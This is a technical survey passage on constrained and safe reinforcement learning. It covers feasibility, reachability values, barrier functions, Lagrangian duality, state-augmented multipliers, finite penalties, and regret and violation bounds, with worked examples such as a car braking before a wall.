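*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraint the task imposes from the one the algorithm checks. A state is "initially feasible" if some policy passes the check there. It is "endlessly feasible" if, in addition, every policy that passes the check always leads to another state where some policy can pass it. A shorter look-ahead loosens the check, which makes more states initially feasible but fewer endlessly feasible. In a braking simulation with steps of a tenth of a second,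 short look-aheads let the car arrive too fast, and it crashed from states where it could have stopped. A look-ahead of ten steps almost eliminated the problem, but one second is only long enough to stop from 10 metres per second, so a faster car would need a longer look-ahead.

### Three functions that mark the feasible states

Instead of looking ahead step by step, an algorithm can use a function whose value at the present state summarises the whole future. The Hamilton-Jacobi reachability value, which comes from control theory, is the worst value the constraint will ever take:

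$$V_g^{\pi}(s) = \max_{h \ge 0}\, g(s_h), \qquad V_g^{*}(s) = \min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(s).$$

A policy's feasible set consists of the states where $V_g^{\pi}(s) \le 0$, and the largest set of those where $V_g^{*}(s) \le 0$. The worst moment is either now or later, which gives the recursions

$$V_g^{\pi}(s) = \max\{g(s),\, V_g^{\pi}(s')\}, \qquad V_g^{*}(s) = \max\Big\{g(s),\, \min_a V_g^{*}(s')\Big\}.$$

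For the car, $V_g^* = -d + v^2/20$. It is 5 in the opening example, which is the number of metres the car lacks.

In practice, algorithms add a discount factor so that repeated updates converge to a single answer:

$$V_g^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \max\{g(s),\, V_g^{\pi}(s')\}.$$

The discounted value approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For smaller $\gamma$ it can be too low, making an infeasible state look feasible, because the right-hand side averages the maximum with a number that is never larger. For example, if $g$ is −10 now and 0.05 at every later step, the true value is 0.05 and the state is infeasible, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted value is about −0.05 and the state looks feasible.

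A control barrier function $B$ works differently, by marking out a region that the agent can always stay inside. It must be positive wherever the constraint is broken, and in every state some action must satisfy

$$B(s') \le (1-\alpha)\,B(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. (The general definition allows other functions of $B$ on the right.) If $B(s) \le 0$, such an action leads to another state with $B(s') \le 0$, so an agent that always takes one stays in the region and never breaks the constraint.

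Yang and colleagues use $B = -d + kv^2$ for the car. With $k = 0.05$ this equals the reachability value, but the two constraints make the car drive differently. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the constraint on $B$ allows a car with 10 metres to spare to use up at most one metre in the next step, so it slows down early. The reachability constraint lets it continue without slowing down until it reaches the boundary of the feasible set.

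The function $\alpha$ was chosen by trial, without verifying that a suitable action always exists. At $k = 0.05$, it does not always exist. The simulation updates the distance using the speed at the start of each step, so stopping from 20 metres per second takes 21 metres instead of 20. Full braking then raises $B$ by 0.05 per step, and the inequality fails once less than half a metre is left to spare. The mismatch is small, but the barrier's guarantee depends on the inequality holding.

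A third option is the cost value from constrained MDPs. With the same 0-or-1 cost as for unsafe states, it satisfies

$$V_c^{\pi}(s) = c(s) + \gamma V_c^{\pi}(s'),$$

and $V_c^{\pi}(s) = 0$ exactly when the policy never breaks the constraint after starting from $s$. The threshold has to be zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.1 accepts a state from which a single violation is certain in 230 steps, because $0.99^{230}$ is just under 0.1. Ten steps later the value has risen to 0.11 and the agent is over the threshold, possibly with no way back. The cost value also gives a narrow escape and a wide berth the same score. Yang and colleagues therefore consider the reachability value better suited to constraints that measure a distance.

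### When a function finds only part of the largest set

For both the reachability value and the cost value, which states pass depends on the policy the function evaluates. If the algorithm evaluates the policy it is currently optimising, a state passes whenever some policy is safe from there, so the passing states make up all of $S^*$. This evaluation is difficult because the data usually come from a slightly different policy. Many algorithms instead use the value of a fixed earlier policy and require both the current state and the next one to pass, but this recovers only the earlier policy's feasible set.

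Suppose the earlier policy never brakes harder than 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so the constraint excludes a car travelling at that speed 30 metres from the wall, even though the car could easily stop by braking harder. Yang and colleagues cite a method, feasible policy iteration, that can recover such states. It replaces the fixed policy after each round and provably expands the feasible set until it reaches the largest one.

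A valid barrier function guarantees a safe region, but its definition does not require that region to be large. The region's size depends on the function the designer chooses.

| Condition on the car | Distance required at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|
| Can avoid the wall for the next second | 15 metres |
| Reachability value at most 0, or cost value 0, for the best policy | 20 metres |
| The same, for a policy that brakes half as hard | 40 metres |
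| Barrier with $k = 0.05$ | 20 metres |
| Barrier with $k = 0.5$ | 200 metres |

The theory covers deterministic systems and exact functions. Computing the reachability value on a grid takes time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers use neural networks for larger problems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors can invalidate the guarantee, because an agent may leave a region that the network classifies as safe. Safety filters built from these regions have the same limitation.

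### Averages over starting states

The standard constrained MDP averages the cost value over starting states and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose that 2 percent of episodes start with the car at 20 metres per second and 15 metres from the wall, and the rest at the same speed but 50 metres away. A crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. With a threshold of 0.05, a policy can be feasible even if the car crashes in every episode of the first group. The threshold also allows crashes in another 3 percent of episodes, all of them avoidable.

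Tightening the threshold to 0.01 doesn't solve this, because no policy is then feasible, even though a careful policy could protect every car that starts 50 metres away. The average depends on both the starting states, which the agent can't change, and the agent's behaviour.

Yu and colleagues treat feasible and infeasible starting states differently. From feasible states, their agent maximises reward while keeping the reachability value at or below zero. From infeasible states, it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation, so a car that cannot avoid a violation brakes as hard as it can. If the starting states include all of $S^*$, every policy that satisfies the constraint has the largest possible feasible set. Otherwise, the result does not cover feasible states missing from the starting states.

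### A multiplier for every state

An ordinary Lagrange multiplier is a single weight on cost that rises while the constraint is violated. When each state has its own constraint, each needs its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, because one shared weight would make the agent too timid in safe places and too bold in dangerous ones. Yu and colleagues train the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[-V_r^{\pi}(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_g^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

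while they adjust $\lambda$ to increase it. The algorithm doesn't need to know $S^*$ in advance. From a doomed state, $V_g^\pi(s)$ stays positive whatever the policy does, so the multiplier would grow without limit. Yu and colleagues stop it at a large maximum, at which reducing the violation outweighs almost everything else. They prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum, but with a finite maximum a big enough gain in reward can still justify a violation.

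With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network has to compute them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such networks tend to oscillate. Even a single multiplier lags behind the policy. It keeps rising until the agent is safe, by which time it is too high, and the agent becomes overcautious until it falls again. A network adds errors between states. Let $F(s)$ be the amount by which the cost value exceeds its threshold. Ideally, each update would change $\lambda(s)$ in proportion to $F(s)$. A gradient step of size $\tau$ on the network's parameters $w$ instead changes it by approximately

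$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\left[F(\tilde s)\;\nabla_w\lambda_w(\tilde s)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\right],$$

where $\tilde s$ ranges over the sampled states. A violation in one state can therefore raise the penalty in a harmless state nearby. If the policy stops visiting a hazard, later updates can also erase the penalty there.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a quadratic penalty with strength $\mu$, which makes the effective weight on cost in each state

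$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{0,\; \lambda(s) + \mu F(s)\}.$$

If $\lambda = 2$, $\mu = 5$ and $F = 0.3$, the policy responds to a weight of 3.5 before the multiplier changes. The network is then fitted to these targets by ordinary regression instead of by following the gradient above.

The method uses the cost value with a threshold of 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues relax from zero to prevent overcautious policies. The formula suggests why this is necessary. A cost value is never negative, so with a threshold of zero the target could never be lower than the current multiplier, and penalties could only rise. But with their discount factor of 0.99, a positive threshold brings back the problem of distant violations described above.

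They prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the sequence of policies is also optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent every function exactly, that each policy update finds the true minimum, and that $F$ is convex in the policy. Convexity fails in simple navigation tasks where one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right. Both have zero cost, but the policy that averages their actions drives into the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual remedy, which replaces policies with the frequencies of their states and actions, is hard to extend to a separate constraint for each state.

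Their experiments therefore matter more than the proof. They combined the method with soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, and trained it for 4 million steps on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds each. The tasks included steering simple vehicles to a target and making simulated animals run below a speed limit. Their method had the best overall combination of reward and cost among the eight algorithms compared. It oscillated much less than an earlier multiplier network trained by gradient ascent. Two other stabilised methods, which use a single multiplier, were steadier than the basic version but often earned less reward. When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but went back to gradient updates, the oscillations increased, so the regression step also seems to reduce them.

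The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the vehicle's speed rose, the area of high penalty around each obstacle grew, matching its longer braking distance. The earlier network rated almost everywhere as dangerous at high speed.

The overall comparison rescales reward and cost within each task, from the worst algorithm to the best, so it shows the ranking better than the size of the differences. It also uses the average cost per episode, which can't show how many states or episodes still have violations.

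### Safety without a time limit

When transitions are random, an agent may have a good chance of staying safe from a state without being certain to. Over an unlimited time, the gap between the two turns out to be narrower than it looks. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems in which the next state is a continuous function of the present state and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent and have the same distribution, and the set of safe states is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Their lemma says that these two statements are equivalent:

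- The safe set contains a nonempty region that the system, once inside, never leaves, with probability one.
- From at least one state, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever.

The first statement implies the second. For the converse, suppose there is no such region. Then from every safe state the system has some chance of eventually leaving the safe set. Because the safe set is compact and the system is continuous, there are a number of steps $n$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that, from every safe state, the chance of leaving within $n$ steps is at least $p$. The probability of surviving $k$ blocks of $n$ steps is then at most $(1-p)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. For example, if $p$ is one in 1,000 and $n$ is 100, the chance of surviving a million steps is below one in 20,000.

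Compactness is essential here. Suppose a robot walks away from a cliff forever, with a 1 percent risk of falling at the first step and half the previous risk at each later step. Its total risk is at most 2 percent, although no state is free of risk. In a bounded space, the robot could not keep moving away.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the disturbances have full support on a known compact set, meaning that values near every point in it have positive probability. The region can then be chosen so that no sequence of disturbances from the set, however unlikely, pushes the system out. Finding this region requires knowing only the dynamics and the set of disturbances, not their distribution.

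The lemma describes a system without actions, so in reinforcement learning it applies to one fixed policy at a time, provided the system combined with that policy is still continuous. Under these conditions, a joint chance constraint with no time limit is much stricter than its threshold suggests, because even a policy allowed to fail in 99 percent of episodes needs a region in which it can never fail. If no policy creates such a region, the designer has to set a time limit, as Paternain and colleagues do, or accept that a violation will eventually happen. Random exploration makes the requirement harder to meet because the policy's own randomness acts as a disturbance. If the agent gives every action some probability in every state, the region must be safe under any sequence of actions.

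Where the region exists, the chance constraint still allows more starting states than an almost-sure one. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. At distance $r$ from the centre, the next step multiplies the distance by $|0.5 + (0.4 + r^2)\,d|$, where the disturbance $d$ lies between −1 and 1 and is usually near 0. This factor is at most $0.9 + r^2$, so the system can't move outwards if $r^2 \le 0.1$. This inner disc is the largest region in which the system stays safe under every disturbance, and it covers 10 percent of the safe set.

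A system that starts outside the inner disc must reach it before leaving the outer one. Wu and colleagues use sampled disturbances to estimate the probability that it does. If reaching the inner disc takes at most $K$ steps, they guarantee safety forever with probability at least $0.97^K$, which is 97 percent for one step and 63 percent for 15. This guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence over the samples. Averaged over three runs, the states with a guaranteed probability of at least 80 percent covered 43 percent of the safe set. An earlier method that certifies only a fixed number of steps also has a bound of $0.97^K$, but its $K$ counts every step of operation, so the guarantee is below 5 percent after 100 steps.

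## Replacing a constraint by a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For limits on expected cost, a constrained MDP is close to being just a convenient way to choose the penalty, because some penalty gives the same best value as the constraint. However, unsafe policies may achieve the same value under that penalty, so it may not lead to the same policy as the constraint.

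### The Lagrangian

Take a limit $\xi$ on expected cumulative cost. The Lagrangian folds it into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi}(\rho) - \lambda\left(V_c^{\pi}(\rho) - \xi\right).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\xi$ is constant, so if reward and cost have the same discount factor, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$.

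Let $d(\lambda)$ be the maximum of $L$ over all policies, and $P^*$ the highest reward of any feasible policy. A feasible policy has cost at most $\xi$, so the second term of $L$ is nonnegative for that policy, and $d(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on $P^*$. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this bound. The minimum is $D^* = \min_\lambda d(\lambda)$, and $D^* - P^*$ is the duality gap.

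For each policy, $L$ is a straight line in $\lambda$. The maximum of many straight lines is convex, so an algorithm can find the minimum of $d$ by moving downhill. The slope at $\lambda$ is $\xi - V_c^{\pi}(\rho)$ for the policy that is best at that $\lambda$, which gives the alternating, or primal-dual, update:

1. Train a policy $\pi_k$ to maximise the reward $r - \lambda_k c$.
2. Set $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k}(\rho) - \xi)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

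The weight on cost, $\lambda$, rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Training the policy to convergence before every change of $\lambda$ takes a lot of computation, so practical versions usually update the policy and $\lambda$ together, changing $\lambda$ more slowly.

### Why the duality gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that $D^* = P^*$ if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies the constraint (the Slater condition). This isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it turns right at both of two successive junctions, and 0 otherwise. A policy that always turns right earns 1, and one that always turns left earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns right half the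 time at each junction, which earns 0.25 in expectation rather than 0.5, the average of the two rewards.

The proof averages something else, the discounted frequency of each state and action:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_h = s,\, a_h = a).$$

Reward and cost are both linear in $\nu_\pi$, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. In the example, the left-turning agent never reaches the second junction, so the third policy turns right half the time at the first junction and always turns right at the second. It earns 0.5, the average of the two original policies' rewards.

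The highest achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, because some policy achieves any point on the straight line between two points on the curve. The curve therefore has a tangent at $\xi$ that lies on or above it everywhere. If $\lambda^*$ is the slope of that tangent, no policy can score more than $P^*$ on the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, so the gap is zero. The multiplier is thus the rate at which the highest achievable reward rises as the budget grows.

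The Slater condition ensures that $\xi$ isn't at the far left of the curve, where the tangent could be vertical and no finite multiplier would do. It also limits how large the multiplier can be. If a policy $\bar\pi$ has an expected cost $m$ below the budget, its Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ is at least $V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho) + \lambda^* m$. This can't exceed $P^*$, so

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{P^* - V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho)}{m}.$$

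With 100 undiscounted steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a margin of 5, the multiplier is at most 20. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of bound to keep the multiplier in a fixed range during learning.

The theorem also needs a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap when a policy must do well under the worst of several possible models. The worst model for reward and the worst for cost can differ, so no single set of frequencies describes both. In the example, the gap disappears when the uncertain probability has only one possible value.

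### The extra error with neural networks

A neural network can represent only some policies, so the gap is no longer exactly zero. Paternain and colleagues assume that for every policy the network can produce another whose action probabilities differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in total in each state. If $B_r$ and $B_c$ bound the size of the reward and cost, the value $D_\theta^*$ of the network's dual problem satisfies

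$$P^* \;\ge\; D_\theta^* \;\ge\; P^* - \left(B_r + \lambda_\varepsilon^* B_c\right)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\varepsilon^*$ is the best multiplier for a constraint tightened by $B_c\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With both bounds at 1, a multiplier of 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 costs at most 0.3, on a scale where the maximum return is 100. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 could cost 30.

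The second figure may be closer to practice. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that networks in the literature typically output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't approximate every random policy. For example, a network that outputs one mean can't represent a policy that swerves left or right with equal probability. The convergence result for the alternating update also assumes that the learning algorithm nearly maximises $r - \lambda c$ for every $\lambda$.

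They tested the update on a small grid where the agent could cross a river by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. The gap effectively vanished with exact maximisation, and shrank more slowly with a single policy-gradient step per update. When they forced neighbouring squares to share action probabilities, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task.

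### When the right multiplier gives the wrong policy

Suppose an agent makes one choice. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget for expected cost is 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $\theta$, its expected reward and cost are both $\theta$, so the best feasible policy has $\theta = 0.5$. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = \theta - \lambda(\theta - 0.5) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta + 0.5\,\lambda.$$

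| Multiplier | Probability of the risky action that maximises the Lagrangian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | Exceeds the budget |
| Exactly 1 | Any value from 0 to 1 | Feasible only up to 0.5, optimal only at 0.5 |
| Above 1 | 0 | Feasible, but earns nothing |

The dual function is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.5, the best feasible reward, so the duality gap is zero. Even with this correct multiplier, an algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may return a policy that always takes the risky action. The multiplier would also be 1 for a budget of 0.1 or 0.9, so it does not determine how often the agent should take the risk.

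The alternating update never settles here. With $\eta = 0.3$ and a starting multiplier of 0, the agent takes the risky action every time until $\lambda$ reaches 1.05. It then switches to the safe action, $\lambda$ falls to 0.9, and the agent switches back. Averaged over these later rounds, the agent meets the budget exactly, but its policy in each round is either to always take the risk or to never take it.

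Such ties are common because the best policy under a constraint may have to be random, and a random policy can maximise the penalised reward only if the actions it mixes have equal value. In a large problem, a tie matters little if the agent rarely visits the one state where it has to randomise, because a slightly higher multiplier then loses little reward.

No choice of rewards for the two actions makes $\theta = 0.5$ the only best choice, because the expected reward is linear in $\theta$ and so has its maximum at 0, at 1 or everywhere. A limit on expected cost can therefore express a preference that rewards for individual steps cannot.

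One can write an unconstrained objective that does, such as

$$V_r^{\pi}(\rho) - 2\max\left\{0,\; V_c^{\pi}(\rho) - 0.5\right\}.$$

In the example, this rises until $\theta = 0.5$ and then falls. But the maximum applies to an average over episodes, so the agent can't compute the penalty for a single step or even a single episode.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) study such differences in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, comparing 17 ways to state an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. The objective above belongs to a class they call outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, which applies a function to several expected returns. They argue that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques, and they suspect that the most expressive are intractable in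 general. Limits on expected cost seem to be a tractable exception within the outer multi-objective class, because expected reward and expected cost are linear in the frequencies of states and actions.

Their comparison also requires a complete ranking of policies. A constraint alone does not rank infeasible policies, but learning often starts from one and requires a way to identify improvements. The Lagrangian ranks all policies, which is one reason to use it even when some of its maximisers are infeasible.

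### Storing the multiplier in the state

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) examine what their earlier zero-gap theorem leaves open. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step is optimal and gives a third of the time to each place.

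No fixed weights reliably lead to this policy. If a step at the base is worth 1 and a step in either region is worth less, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there forever. If all three are worth 1, every policy is optimal for the weighted reward. The optimal policies for the constrained problem always maximise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, but sometimes every other policy does too.

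Their solution is to let the agent keep switching. During training, it learns a policy that depends on both the state and the multipliers and maximises the penalised reward for each value of the multipliers. Once deployed, the agent continues to update the multipliers from its own experience. The multiplier for a region then records how far the agent has fallen behind there, and the agent goes back when the deficit grows large enough.

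Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent run this way meets every requirement in its long-run average with probability one. They also prove that its average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far one step can be from a requirement. The proof assumes the Slater condition and unbiased estimates of each policy's averages. In a larger test, an agent had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

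The guarantee doesn't cover short periods, and an agent can be far over its limit before it compensates. That is harmless when the task is to monitor regions, but a driver can't make up for a crash by driving carefully afterwards. The guarantee also no longer holds once the updates stop, since any single policy in the sequence may not be close to optimal. The average of all the policies would work, but averaging a network's parameters doesn't average its policies, and storing every version is impractical.

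Tran and colleagues want a single policy to deploy, so they remove the ties. They add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective and a quadratic term in the multiplier, both with strength $\tau$. In the one-step example with $\tau = 0.01$, the modified problem has one solution, with $\lambda$ just under 1 and $\theta$ about 0.51. The final policy is now nearly right but slightly over budget, so the designer would have to tighten the limit a little. In their simulated test, the method settled, while the version without these terms oscillated more.

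### When a finite penalty is enough

The difficulties above come from a budget that permits some harm. If the agent must never fail, it has nothing to trade off and no need to randomise. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the feasible states and to actions that keep the agent in them. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty for failure can then be enough, and that any larger penalty also works. With such a penalty, every policy that maximises the penalised reward from all feasible states is both safe and optimal for the constrained problem.

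They assume that transitions are deterministic, rewards are bounded, the agent starts in a feasible state, and failure ends the episode. They also assume that an agent that leaves the feasible states fails within $T$ steps whatever it does. Discounting then shrinks a penalty $p$ to no less than $\gamma^T p$, so a large enough $p$ outweighs anything the agent could gain. It is sufficient for $p$ to exceed

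$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\bar r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $\bar r$ is the highest reward available outside the feasible states, and $V_{\min}$ is the best safe policy's lowest value over all feasible states. $\Delta$ is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the feasible states minus the lowest reward for one that stays inside.

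The car approaching a wall has a top speed of 20 metres per second, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Once a crash is unavoidable, it happens within two seconds, so $T = 20$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of 25 is enough at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the formula requires a penalty of more than 4 million, because discounting makes a crash 20 steps away count for very little.

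The limit on the time to failure rules out harms that can be made arbitrarily small. Suppose an agent chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a$ and cost $a^2$, and the budget is zero. The penalised reward $a - \lambda a^2$ is highest at $a = 1/(2\lambda)$ for any $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, so the agent still violates the constraint under any finite penalty. The Slater condition fails here, as it does whenever costs can't be negative and the budget is zero.

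Random transitions are another difficulty. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to still hold if the agent can stay in a region that is safe under every disturbance. Without such a region, they expect a large penalty to make the policy worse, and they recommend a limit on risk instead. It is also unknown whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the values, because changing the value of an unsafe state can then alter the values of safe ones.

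*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks the budget in the state, much as Sauté RL does, but replaces the infinite penalty for overspending with a bounded one. This penalty equals the change in a function of the tracked budget, so when the penalties are added up, all the function's values cancel except the first and last. This makes the method easier to analyse, but the bounded penalty no longer guarantees with probability one that the agent stays within budget.

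### Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

The main argument for a penalty is simplicity. It changes one line of the reward function, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can then be used, including those not designed for safety. Massiani and colleagues point to a benchmark by Ray and colleagues on the Safety Gym tasks, in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraint and outperformed CPO, a specialised constrained algorithm. But these penalty methods adjust the weight on cost during training, so the result doesn't show that a fixed weight is enough.

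A penalty can also help an agent whose state already includes its accumulated cost. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compares versions of soft actor-critic with and without each of these two components. In a grid world, the agent earned a good reward and satisfied the constraint only when it had both. In a driving task, the agent with only the accumulated cost in its state was safe but too cautious, and adding the penalty corrected this.

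The case for a constraint is that its threshold has a meaning outside the algorithm, while the right penalty weight depends on the rest of the problem. In the one-step example, the agent never takes the risky action when the weight is 1.1. If that action's reward rises from 1 to 1.2, the agent always takes it under the same weight. A budget of 0.5 gives the same policy for both rewards. Paternain and colleagues argue that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the cost of the policy it produces.

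Even when a penalty is sufficient in theory, the weight it needs can be sensitive to the rest of the reward, as a satellite simulation in *Safe Value Functions* shows. The satellite had to reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward only for reaching the target, any positive penalty for failure was enough. Designers usually add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and these raised the penalty required. It had to be about 111 when the reward was for being near the right altitude at any speed, and about 136 when the reward instead discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster.

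Choosing a very large penalty to be sure it suffices can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, which would mean the penalty still has to be tuned.

If the multiplier is learned, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight but still has to choose how fast the multiplier changes. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' test of the ordinary primal-dual update, the multiplier for one region crossed the critical value of 1 at about iteration 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about iteration 390,000. The multiplier kept rising during that delay, and the agent's temporary violations were larger than when the state included the multiplier.

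## What has been proved about learning under constraints

The duality results assume that an algorithm can find the best policy for any given multiplier. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can't do that at first, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Proofs about learning give upper bounds on how many episodes the agent needs and how much harm it does while learning. Most of them concern a limit on expected cumulative cost. Under such a limit, an episode counts as safe if the expected cost of its policy is within the budget, even if the episode's actual cost exceeds it.

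### Kinds of guarantee

Suppose the agent learns for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, without discounting, and rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. Let $\pi_k$ be its policy in episode $k$ and $P^*$ the highest reward of any feasible policy. The violation in episode $k$ is $v_k = V_c^{\pi_k}(\rho) - \xi$, which is negative if the policy stays below the budget, and $[v_k]_+$ is the larger of $v_k$ and zero.

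| Guarantee | What it limits | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Sample complexity | The number of episodes before the algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy | Any amount of harm during training |
| Regret | $\sum_k (P^* - V_r^{\pi_k}(\rho))$, the reward lost while learning | High reward from unsafe policies |
| Signed cumulative violation | $\sum_k v_k$ | Unsafe episodes, if cautious ones offset them |
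| Positive cumulative violation | $\sum_k [v_k]_+$ | Unsafe episodes, if they are few or slight |
| Safety of every episode | $v_k \le 0$ for all $k$, with high probability | Single episodes whose actual cost exceeds the budget |

Regret and violation bounds are useful if they grow more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, because the average regret or violation per episode then goes to zero. For example, a total of $\sqrt{K}$ is 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode.

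"Zero violation with high probability" can mean that the returned policy is safe, that the signed sum of violations is at most zero, or that every policy used during training is safe. In each case, the probability refers to the randomness of learning, not to single episodes.

### How unsafe episodes cancel

Suppose the budget is 25 and the policies in four episodes have expected costs of 30, 20, 30 and 20. The violations are +5, −5, +5 and −5. Their signed sum is zero, although half the episodes are unsafe, while their positive parts add up to 10. After 1,000 episodes of this pattern, the signed sum is still zero and the positive sum is 2,500. Regret can cancel in the same way, because a policy that exceeds the budget may have a higher return than $P^*$.

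*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses the term "error cancellations" for cases where episodes under budget offset episodes over it. The paper analyses two methods that avoid such cancellations and two that may not. The first two solve a linear program before each episode to find the best policy that meets the budget under the most favourable costs and transitions consistent with the data. The policy's true violation is then no larger than the estimation error, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ episodes, so the positive violations over $K$ episodes add up to order $\sqrt{K}$.

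The drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, every linear program has about 5 million variables in one version and about 50,000 in the other. The remaining two methods use Lagrange multipliers and need much less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed sums. They suspected that the methods, rather than the proof, caused this limitation. The alternating update in the previous section supports their suspicion, since it switches forever between always taking the risk and never taking it.

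*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a first bound on positive violations for a multiplier method, but the method was still computationally demanding. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues proved such a bound for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. They stabilise the update with the two terms that Tran and colleagues later adopted to remove ties, and they bound both regret and positive violation at order $K^{0.93}$.

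A bound on the sum of positive violations also limits the number of unsafe episodes. Each episode that exceeds the budget by at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the sum, so a total of $K^{\alpha}$ allows at most $K^{\alpha}/\varepsilon$ of them. For $\alpha = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a million episodes, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1 percent. For $\alpha = 0.93$, the limit is more than a million, so every episode could be unsafe. Ignoring constants, the limit falls below the total number of episodes only after about $10^{14}$ episodes.

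The algorithm did better in simulation than this suggests. Müller and colleagues tested it on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the constraint, while the stabilised method's oscillations died down. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. But the plotted runs used settings chosen by experiment, because the settings from the proof needed many episodes to show a benefit.

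### Reaching the best possible rate

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improves both bounds to order $\sqrt{K}$, also without linear programs. Its multiplier is zero if the current policy seems to meet the budget and $C = (H+1)/m$ otherwise, where $m$ is the Slater margin, the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the budget. With $H = 50$ steps and a margin of $m = 5$, $C$ is 10.2.

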